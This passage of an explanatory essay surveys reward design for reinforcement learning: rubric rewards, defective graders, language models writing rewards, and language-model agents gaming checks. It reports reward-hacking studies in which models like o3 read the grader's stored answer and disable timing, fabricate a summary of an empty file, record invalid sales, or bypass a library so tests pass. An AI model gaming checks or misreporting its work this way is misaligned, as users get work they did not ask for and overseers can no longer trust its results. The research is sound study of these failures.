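$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

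An invented rubric for a question about a sudden, severe headache might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to seek emergency care | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists other warning signs | 3 | Yes | No |
| Asks which medicines the person takes | 2 | Yes | No |
| Recommends a dose without knowing the person's history | −4 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **10/14 = 0.71** | **9/14 = 0.64** |

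Training would favour the first answer even though it includes a dangerous dose. The doctor who wrote the rubric gave that criterion a heavy weight, but the other criteria outweigh it. To reverse this, the penalty would have to exceed 5, the total weight of the two criteria that only the first answer meets. This is the same kind of error as setting the collision penalties too low for driving. The author of a rubric doesn't need to know about discount factors, but still has to work out how many points an answer could gain from the other criteria.

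Expert rubrics can be cheap to use. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a set of 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each. The researchers trained a small model on four-fifths of the prompts and kept the rest for validation. The grading cost about $12, and the average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 before declining.

### Criteria from experts and from models

Each prompt needs its own rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that one fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question, because it missed particular requirements and common errors. The medical training set that Mahmoud and colleagues used has 12,519 prompts. A doctor who spent ten minutes on each rubric would need about 2,100 hours, or a working year, so there is a strong incentive to have a language model write them.

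Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much that lowers quality. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference and had annotators write 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria from each instruction alone. Language models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves and with the annotators' rubric.

| Judge | Correct without a rubric | With its own rubric | With the human rubric |
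|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The judge is the same in all three columns, so the gap of 22 to 28 points between the last two comes from the criteria. Sampling more rubrics from the model or having it revise them did not close the gap. The five methods tested for generating rubrics recovered 26 to 54 percent of the human criteria.

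Most of the missing criteria were ones nobody states. One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which is impossible. The human rubric required the answer to admit this and define a workable subset. The model's rubric required specific libraries instead, so the judge rejected the honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to be complete. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required asking the user for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic with a made-up one.

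The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs that mislead a superficial judge, for example because the worse answer is longer or better formatted. Without a rubric, two of the judges in the table scored below chance, which would be very unlikely on a random sample.

Other results are mixed. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that a small model's rubrics for HealthBench lacked the clinically grounded criteria found in the human-written ones, and that showing the model rubrics for similar questions helped. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a review, adds that a model gives inflated scores when it grades with a rubric it wrote. By contrast, *RUBAS* (2026) compared rubrics from three recent models with a human-revised version on 200 training tasks about agent safety and found broadly similar scoring, though the human-revised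 version was generally stricter. Because people revised that rubric rather than writing it from scratch, it may share some omissions with the models' rubrics. I would therefore read the result more as evidence that models apply known safety concerns consistently than that their rubrics are complete.

Experts may not have to write criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that models wrote better rubrics when they could consult a reference answer. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) goes further by training a rubric generator to find criteria on which expert writing beats the model's. It then trains the model on those criteria and repeats both steps until no discernible gap remains. The expert only has to have done the job well, even if, like some good waiters, they can't explain how. According to the paper, the learned rubrics do not yet fully capture what makes the experts' writing good.

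### More points and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong model as the grader, and had three leading models check the grades. When the weak grader judged that the model had learned to meet a new criterion, all three checkers rejected that judgment in 39 percent of cases early in medical training and 65 percent later. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted something that was only roughly on the right topic.

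A more accurate grader did not solve the other problem, which was that training improved answers by the rubric but made them worse in other respects. After medical training with the strong grader, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. On a scale of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

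The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Criteria that check whether a statement is true, or forbid something, carried 8.6 percent. A model can therefore raise its score by adding material, and it loses little when some of it is wrong. Rubric writers have the same difficulty as the designer of the waiter's reward, since it is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could mislead.

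Experts do somewhat better than the program that generated these rubrics. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, prohibitions and correctness checks carry 22.5 percent of the weight. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational, that they ran each condition only once, and that their checkers are also language models.

They also offer a way to decide when to stop training, for which the training score was no use because it kept rising. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose, then levelled off within 100 training steps of the point where the checkers' scores peaked. The measure partly supplies what Goldilocks' Law lacks, a method for finding how far a flawed reward can be optimised before the results get worse.

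Most other remedies try to make the rubric or the grader harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the criteria at every step, so the rubric varies during training, and *RubricArmor* repairs the rubric before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a grader so they can see exactly when a model begins to exploit them.

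### Graders for sale

AI companies now buy much of this work. A vendor supplies a task, a simulated workplace such as a copy of a sales database, and a grader, which may be a rubric or a program. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered input from 18 people in the business. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. Their sources named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said a grader needs "many many iterations" to achieve it. Finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

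Auriel W, who has spent years reading what agents do in such environments, describes the results from the buyer's side in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*. One grader rewarded a customer support agent when the ticket changed from open to resolved, so the agent learned to click "resolve" whether or not it had solved the problem. Anyone who has worked in customer support would have spotted that this proxy was badly chosen. In a simulated sales system, a software bug returned out-of-date records, so the agent was penalized for sensible decisions and learned to avoid the correct procedure. Neither a domain expert nor a reinforcement learning researcher is especially likely to find an ordinary bug like this.

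Since commercial tasks are mostly private, the best figures come from public ones. *Veritas* (2026) reports defects in official graders that its researchers confirmed by running test solutions:

| Benchmark | Tasks checked | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong result or reject a correct one |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed |
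| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept a near miss, and in 24 more the database check passes an agent that did nothing |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 accept a corrupted output |

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found that incorrect code could pass the tests in 28.5 percent of 49 tasks from one popular benchmark and in 25 percent of 20 tasks from a training environment. OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. An automated review flagged 200 tasks as broken, and experienced software engineers flagged 249.

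The harm from such errors depends on their pattern. Suppose a grader passes 90 percent of correct solutions and, at random, 30 percent of wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn more on average, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly. If the grader instead passes one particular wrong solution every time, that solution earns 1 while a correct one earns 0.9 on average, so training favors the wrong solution. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites theory and experiments for both effects, including a study in which making half of the training graders too permissive lowered a model's true capability by 7 points. Most of the defects in the table are consistent rather than random.

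The human contributors can fail too. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a 404 Media report that people OpenAI paid to train its models had cheated by using AI. A company that pays for human common sense may therefore get a language model's approximation of it. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, say that Chinese laboratories rarely assign enough staff to check the environments they buy, partly because project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities.

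### Right answers and unseen reasoning

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques (turning forces in the joints) from the standard reward for their simulated robots, because people can't see torque in a video. A real robot trained on such judgments might wear out its motors even if every judge approved of its behavior. For the same reason, no number of comparisons will teach a robot to avoid damaging a wine cabinet outside the camera's view.

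A grader often doesn't see a language model's reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey that extends to medicine, finance and science, argues that in complex reasoning the path to a solution matters as much as the answer. A reward for the final answer is 0 for every word except the last, so it can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. A model that misreads a blood test and happens to name the right drug gets the same reward as one that read the test correctly, but it may harm the next patient. An investment forecast can likewise come true for reasons unrelated to the analysis.

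The alternative that the survey describes is to score each step of the reasoning:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k\Big]$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward for step $k$ of $K$, and $J$ is the expected total reward, which training increases. Rewarding each step gives the model more guidance, but somebody has to know whether each step is sound. A clerk with an answer key can check the name of a drug, but checking the interpretation of a blood test takes a doctor or a grader that has learned from doctors.

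Learning the reward this way suits most contributors, because they need little knowledge of machine learning. One founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and skill at prompting matter more than machine learning for creating tasks, and the contractors of 2017 needed even less expertise. The demand for domain experts grows, however, from one who advises on a reward function to hundreds who write or check criteria for thousands of questions. The small team that assembles their work still needs reinforcement learning expertise, because a doctor who sees one rubric at a time cannot notice that nine-tenths of the total weight across all the rubrics rewards saying more.

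## Having a language model write the reward

Much of what companies pay human judges for is common sense, such as knowing that restaurant guests dislike broken glass. Language models learn from huge amounts of text about restaurants, accidents and complaints, so a designer might hope that a model would fill in what a short instruction leaves out. The model could score the agent's behaviour directly or write the reward function as a computer program.

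### Asking a model whether the agent did well

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried using OpenAI's GPT-3 to score an agent's behavior. They argued that training on internet text gives such models "commonsense priors about human behavior", so a user should need only a short description or a few examples of the desired behavior. After each run of a game, a small program turned the outcome into text. GPT-3 received this text along with a description of the game, the user's objective and the question of whether the outcome met that objective. Another program converted GPT-3's answer to 1 or 0, which became the agent's reward.

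| Game | Correct rewards, GPT-3 | Correct rewards, comparison | Accuracy of trained agent, GPT-3 | Accuracy of trained agent, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or refusing a split of money | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% |
| Two-player games with four outcomes | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% |
| Negotiating over books, hats and balls | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% |

In the money and negotiation games, the baseline was an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples. In the two-player games, it was GPT-3 prompted without the user's objective.

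A user who would refuse any split that gave them less than 30 percent could convey this to GPT-3 with one example and a short explanation. With the example alone, GPT-3's accuracy was about 32 points lower. The two-player games were textbook games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, with textbook objectives, such as the greatest total welfare. When Kwon and colleagues shuffled the payoffs, GPT-3 got worse at most of the objectives. They suspect that the original games were in its training text, so some of its apparent common sense may have been memory.

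In a pilot study, ten people each chose a negotiating style and labelled three example negotiations. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave an average of 3.72 to the agent trained on their labels and 1.56 to one trained on the opposite labels. The labels clearly affected the ratings, but the study did not compare the method with any other way of conveying a style.

For each task, the researchers hand-wrote a small program that turned the outcome into text, and GPT-3 could take into account only what that text included. If the text about a waiter's evening lists only the dishes served, GPT-3 cannot infer from common sense that the waiter broke a glass.

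### Generating, training and revising

A robot simulator may run thousands of copies of a task at once, which makes it expensive to consult a large model about each of them. A short program that computes the reward from the simulator's variables is much cheaper. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write such programs and improve them by trial and error, as most human designers do. Their system, also called Eureka, works in a loop:

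1. **Generate.** The model receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that lists the available variables. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. **Train.** A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each function that runs without errors.
3. **Evaluate.** A fitness function, which comes with the task, scores every trained agent. In many of the tasks it simply records success or failure.
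4. **Select.** The system keeps the reward function whose agent scored highest.
5. **Revise.** The model receives that function and a record of how each of its components changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

Writing 16 versions at once protects against faulty code. If each version had an independent 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only once in 65,536 attempts. The record of components gives the model more information than a single score. For example, a component that never changes during training may need a different scale. The researchers ran five rounds of 16 versions and repeated the whole search five times, producing 400 reward functions per task.

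Eureka's rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83 percent of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 percent. The human rewards were a serious comparison because the reinforcement learning researchers who designed the tasks wrote them, and the benchmark's developers had tuned the training settings to suit those rewards. With training in stages, Eureka also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen.

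However, people wrote the fitness function used to compare the rewards, and Eureka had consulted that same function after every round. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that helps the agent learn it. Eureka automates only the second and takes the first as given. Its results show that a model can write a reward that helps an agent learn a task somebody has already defined, but they leave open whether the model can notice what is missing from the definition.

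### Familiar mistakes

Without a search to weed out bad attempts, models make some of the same errors as people. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote rewards for grid worlds in which an agent must, for instance, find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One of its functions gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect this bonus and completed the task only about 5 percent of the time. The model repeated the mistake in the 1998 bicycle reward, even though its training text very probably described that mistake.

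In other cases the model misread the interface, using the wrong number for an action or relying on a variable that wasn't in the documentation. Less often, it made the bonuses too small to have any effect.

The researchers then let the model revise the reward function up to three times. Each time, they trained an agent for 500 short runs and checked for a few warning signs. For example, an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20 percent suggested that the agent was collecting bonuses without finishing the task. The model received the figures and the warning, and rewrote the function.

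| Task | No added reward | Model's first attempt | After revision | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal in a large room | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The table overstates what revision contributed, because the revised version also benefited from a general list of mistakes to avoid. When the first attempt got the same list and a complete description of the interface, the interface errors disappeared and the advantage of revising shrank. Across three models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically clear. So an expert can apparently put part of the reinforcement learning expertise into a page of advice that only has to be written once.

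Interpreting the warnings also required expertise. Simulated running has no finish line, so the success rate was always 0, while the average reward was around 2,000. The system therefore reported reward hacking after every trial. Anyone who knew what the two numbers measured would have ignored these reports, but the model responded by deleting useful parts of its reward.

### Six methods and thirty design choices

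By 2026 many research groups had proposed improvements to Eureka's loop, but they had tested them on different tasks with different models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, put 14 published methods into a common framework called BIRD and compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. The tasks included closing a drawer with a robot arm, caring for a patient with a robot, and making a humanoid walk.

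| Method | How it decides what to build on |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Keeps the reward whose agent scored highest |
| REvolve | Breeds several separate populations of rewards |
| R* | Recombines parts of earlier rewards and refits their weights |
| RF-Agent | Searches a branching tree of earlier attempts |
| CARD | Revises one reward per round, after checking that it ranks past successes above past failures |
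| Reward Design Agent | Rates videos of the agents and never sees the benchmark's score |

All the methods except CARD trained 40 agents per search. REvolve did best in three of the four groups of tasks and came behind the Reward Design Agent on the humanoids. The others were hard to tell apart. CARD did worse, but by less than one would expect given that it trained only four agents per search.

The researchers next switched 30 individual design choices on and off, using three of the methods and nine tasks. Only four choices clearly helped:

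- Judge a reward by the point in training at which the agent scored highest on it, instead of by the end of training.
- Give the model a summary of the feedback.
- Rank the candidates by whether their agents succeed at the task.
- Keep the last four turns of the exchange in the model's prompt.

Showing the model the simulator's source code did not clearly help, and neither did reporting on each component of the reward, although both are central to Eureka. Splitting the task into parts and adding tips on reward engineering also made no clear difference. Opus 5 is much stronger than the models of 2023, so it may no longer need such help, but the researchers could not test this because they did not vary the model.

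They then made a series of small changes to the Reward Design Agent, testing 24 versions on four tasks. The two variants of the resulting method took first and second place across all 21 tasks in a pooled ranking based on the Bradley–Terry model. The second-placed variant was never given the benchmark's score.

Some of the 24 versions included a safeguard that checked, before training, whether each reward gave more to an expert's demonstration than to random movement. It rejected none of about 600 rewards, so on the robot-arm tasks Opus 5 rarely if ever made an error crude enough for this check to catch. The check is much easier to pass than the comparisons that Knox and colleagues applied to driving rewards, which compare a plausible run that ends badly with doing nothing.

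### High scores and strange movements

To find out whether a high score meant good behaviour, two of the researchers watched 257 video clips of trained agents. They rated every clip for completion (whether the agent achieved the task) and most clips for naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). The next table compares their completion ratings with the benchmarks' scores, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

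| Group of tasks | Average score | Average completion rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm at a table | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple moving bodies | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Care for a patient | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The benchmark for humanoids includes a hand-written reference reward for walking and another for crawling. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The humanoids flailed. The walking reward combines an upright posture, a speed near 1 metre per second and low effort, but it does not measure which way the robot faces or how it uses its legs. To rule out training as the cause, the researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand. One hopped backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward.

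Another robot had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on its reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Any nurse would know not to do this, but nobody had thought it needed saying. The robot scored poorly on a separate reward meant to reflect patients' preferences.

People wrote these reference rewards and were responsible for the omissions in them. Most of the methods used a reference reward to choose among the model's proposals, and a thorough search exploits gaps in that reward just as a stronger agent does. But these gaps can't fully explain the problem, because the methods that judged only from video had it too. None of the methods produced agents that were consistently both successful and natural on the care and humanoid tasks.

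Naturalness is also harder to judge. The two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. The size of that gap is uncertain, because the figures rest on 24 and 17 pairs of ratings and both raters co-wrote the study. The raters' confidence is perhaps more informative. They were highly confident in every naturalness rating of a humanoid, but in only 60 percent of those for the robot arm at a table and 47 percent of those for care. People know how a person walks, but they may have no settled idea of how a robot arm should reach for a drawer, in which case a model has no unstated expectation to recover.

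### Describing the goal in more detail

If the problem is that people say too little, a longer description might solve it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested this in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, using simulations of pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway traffic. For each simulation, they took two target rewards from Pan and colleagues and asked Gemini 3, a Google model, to write a matching reward. They measured success with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, on which 1 means complete agreement.

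In one condition, Gemini received only the task and the list of variables. In another, it also received a detailed description written by a model that had seen the target's code. The description of one pandemic target even included numerical trade-offs. For example, one more percentage point of the population in critical condition was to count as much as going from no restrictions to the strictest lockdown.

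The detail often made little difference. For the insulin target that put health first, the coefficient was 0.16 without a description and 0.21 with one. For the pandemic target with the exchange rates, it was near 0 both times. Detail did help with some other targets, raising the coefficient from 0.67 to 1 when the target was simply the average speed of all cars.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a different use of the same description, which they call EARS. First, two copies of the model hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and one as a facilitator, and agree on a small set of measurable features. Then the method invents runs by drawing a random total for each feature, and a judge chooses between them in pairs. No agent has to act in the environment. Each choice restricts the possible weights $w$:

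$$w^\top(\Phi_1-\Phi_2)\ge\epsilon \quad\text{if the judge prefers run 1.}$$

$\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ list the feature totals of the two runs, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. For example, suppose a head waiter prefers an evening with 100 dishes and no broken glasses to one with 120 dishes and one broken glass. The penalty for a broken glass must then be larger than the reward for 20 dishes. The method next looks for a pair whose ranking depends on which of the remaining weights are used, such as 100 dishes with no broken glasses and 150 with one. If the waiter prefers the second evening, the penalty lies between the rewards for 20 and 50 dishes.

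In both columns of the table below, the model works from the detailed description. It either writes the reward directly or judges imagined runs.

| Domain | What the target reward favours | Written directly | From imagined runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Few critical cases, light and stable rules, no tightening while infections are low | Near 0 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic rules | The same without the condition on tightening | 0.58 | 0.71 |
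| Insulin dosing | Low health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin dosing | Low treatment costs and a low risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Highway traffic | Speed, safe distances and gentle acceleration | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Highway traffic | Average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Judging pairs worked much better for the first insulin target and somewhat better for most of the others. With a less detailed description, like one a careful person might write, the score for the first insulin target rose from 0.27 to 0.85, but the score for the first traffic target fell from 0.27 to about 0. The features from the opening conversation mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced them with the simulator's raw variables and used the target reward itself to make the choices, the two insulin scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. The model seems to be good at proposing which of dozens of variables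 might matter.

A low coefficient may not mean a lack of common sense, because some of the targets are odd. The first pandemic target gives the same 10-point penalty for tightening the rules by one level when nobody is infected as for having the entire population critically ill for one time step. A model trained on ordinary views about epidemics would be unlikely to produce this equivalence, and might well soften the penalty even when given the target. The model scored a perfect 1 on average speed, the flawed proxy that led cars in the study by Pan and colleagues to stop on the side road. The scores therefore measure how faithfully the model reproduces a formula, whether or not the formula is good.

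No person made any of the choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge invented runs sensibly, since many of those runs could never happen.

### Letting the model watch

Eureka uses numerical feedback to revise its rewards, but very different behaviours can produce the same numbers. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid that was supposed to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. The agent trained on Eureka's reward threw the package instead. Because the package still reached the target, the success rate did not reveal the problem.

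The Reward Design Agent adds a model that can interpret video. It splits the instruction into subtasks and writes one component of the reward for each. After training, it watches recordings, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score in words. In one round, the humanoid leaned its chest against the package and pushed. The model gave the subtask of placing both hands on the box a score of 0.5, and changed the reward for moving the box:

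$$r_{\text{new}}=r_{\text{forward}}\times\min(c_{\text{left}},c_{\text{right}})$$

Here $c_{\text{left}}$ and $c_{\text{right}}$ measure how well each hand touches the box. If either hand is off the box, the product is 0, so pushing with the chest no longer earns any reward for progress. Over five rounds, the rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although the box reached the target almost from the start.

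Across four humanoid tasks, the average rating was 0.70 for the Reward Design Agent, 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the human-written rewards. Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. A different language model gave these ratings, and it may share the blind spots of the model that designed the rewards.

More importantly for the question of common sense, the instruction already asked the robot to maintain contact, so throwing the package broke a stated rule. Lee and colleagues show that a model with video can enforce this written instruction, which Eureka failed to do. They did not test what happens when the user only asks for the package to be delivered.

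*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that test. Its users name a gait, and the language model works out what it involves. A four-legged robot told to trot might pull itself along with its front legs, dragging its hind legs, and still earn a high reward for moving forward. Most people would see that this is not a trot, but few could write down when each leg should move. ROOT uses a video model to describe what is wrong, and it stores every reward function and its outcome so that the search can return to an earlier attempt.

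Across seven tasks, a video model gave ROOT an average rating of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for earlier methods. Human evaluators favored ROOT less strongly, preferring it in 51 to 63 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no preference. The video model's ratings also sometimes disagreed with physical measurements. For a sideways crab crawl, ROOT had the best video rating, but another method's agent scored higher on a measure based on when its feet touched the ground. Still, the language model supplied a description of trotting that the user never gave, which is a modest example of filling in an unstated expectation.

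### What a video hides

Video doesn't show how hard a robot's hand presses on a patient's arm, so a video model can't detect it, just as the human judges couldn't see torque. In the BIRD study's care tasks, people rated completion well above the benchmark's score because the robot's arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose. From the viewing distance, they often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching its target.

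The study's video model was about as accurate as the human raters on poor and middling agents. On the best agents, its ratings differed from the benchmark's score by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for people. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets less reliable ratings as the agents become good. The model also kept scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. A person noticed the problem, and the researchers refilmed the clips. They also found mistakes in some task descriptions.

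*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving the judge whatever information success depends on, such as the robot's speed. This should work for force too, since the simulator records it. But someone has to realise that force matters before adding it, and a person who has cared for patients is most likely to do so.

A designer can therefore hand a language model much of the work that once required expertise in reinforcement learning. In these benchmarks, current models write the code, adjust the weights and interpret the training records at least as well as the specialists whose rewards they have replaced, though almost all the evidence comes from simulated robots. The need for domain expertise has fallen much less, because a person still has to choose the score used to compare candidate rewards, decide how much an agent may sacrifice for it, and check that the evidence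 shows what it is supposed to show. Since the search is now much more thorough, a gap in that score does more damage than it did when a researcher tried a handful of rewards by hand.

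## Language model agents that pass the check but miss the request

The agent steering the boat in the lagoon had no information about racing except its score, and that lack of information was enough to explain its behaviour. Language models now also work as agents that run commands, edit files and operate other software for a user, and they can often describe what the user meant. If reward functions went wrong only because agents lacked common sense, language model agents should rarely fail in the same way.

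People convey their intentions to a language model agent in two ways. During training, a reward function scores the agent's attempts at many tasks, often by running a program that checks the result. Later, a user types an instruction, and the agent carries it out without receiving any reward. By then, the reward function affects the agent only through the habits it formed in training. Suppose trainers gave a robot waiter 1 point per dish in thousands of simulated restaurants, and its new owner tells it to be careful with the wine cabinet. The instruction is clear, but the waiter's habits may override it. Another owner may forget to mention which tables are reserved, which the waiter could not have learned in training.

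### A model that knew the answer

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides some of the clearest evidence that an agent can pass a check without doing what was asked. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer that it had already calculated. o3's program searched the running scoring code for that answer and returned it. It also switched off a step that the timing depended on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

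METR then asked o3 10 times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted, so its knowledge of users' intentions was inconsistent.

Judging a finished plan when asked directly is easier than noticing the problem while working, but the model's private reasoning also contained the exploits. OpenAI ran METR's classifier on 2,752 earlier queries to o3, and the flagged passages METR read did discuss how to hack the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes similar reasoning by OpenAI models during training, including one model's line "This hack can satisfy the test".

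METR also tried adding a sentence to the instructions for one task, with 20 runs for each version. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned an exploit in most runs. When the instructions presented the work as helping scientists with real consequences, o3 planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs, though it may have recognised the scenario as artificial. METR knows of only one case in which a human tester hacked a task in this way, though testers earned more for high scores. However, the testers had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

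The behaviour was common only in some tasks. METR found it in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one collection of tasks and roughly 30 percent on another, including every run of one task. Agents could read all of the scoring code in the second collection, which made the scoring easier to bypass and may have given them the idea. METR adds that its tests probably resemble the environments in which models learn to get high scores more than those in which they learn to follow instructions. If so, the tests brought out habits that the training reward had built. Telling o3 more about the user's intention could not help much, because o3 already knew the intention but lacked a reason to act on it.

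### Eight chances to score without doing the job

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for the same behaviour in a wider range of tasks. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user would not want.

| Setting | How a model can game it |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Offer the link for rating the service less often to angry customers than to friendly ones |
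| Data entry | Invent a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Tell the user to ignore an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Record invalid sales to reach a quota |
| Easy programming problems | Write code that passes every test, including one that is wrong |
| Hard programming problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, with a tip | Choose a wrong answer after learning that it will score highly |
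| Choice between two actions | Choose the action that people would object to because it earns more reward |

Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. But in one data entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found an empty file, read the checking program, saw that it examined only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

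To find out where this gaming comes from, the researchers compared four pairs of open models, each before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often. The relative increase ranged from 32 to 170 percent; an increase of 170 percent would take a model from gaming 10 percent of runs to gaming 27 percent. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from reasoning written by two models trained with reinforcement learning.

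All these models were trained on mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, which fits the idea that models learn the habit from training with those checks and carry it into other settings. Part of the increase may come from greater skill, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell whether the models learned particular exploits or a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

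All six models in this comparison gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

Some of the settings are ambiguous. A model that passes a faulty test may believe that the user wants the test passed. The researchers accept that some ambiguity may remain, but point out that at least one model rarely gamed most of the settings, so a model could infer the intended reading.

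### The library that the demonstration did not use

An agent can miss the request even when every test is sound. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave GitHub's Copilot coding agent a working data table for web pages, written with the React framework, and asked it to reproduce the table as a reusable library in Angular, another framework. A library is code that runs only as part of other software, so the 222 tests had to run on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. A complete library would pass all the tests.

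The agent did the job 18 times, using either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. In 12 of the runs it could use the tests while it worked and see the names of those that failed, but not their code. The researchers then checked whether the page relied on the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and moving around the table.

| Access to the tests | Model | Scores out of 222 | Runs in which the page bypassed the library for at least one function |
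|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with a warning that they are an aid and not the goal | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
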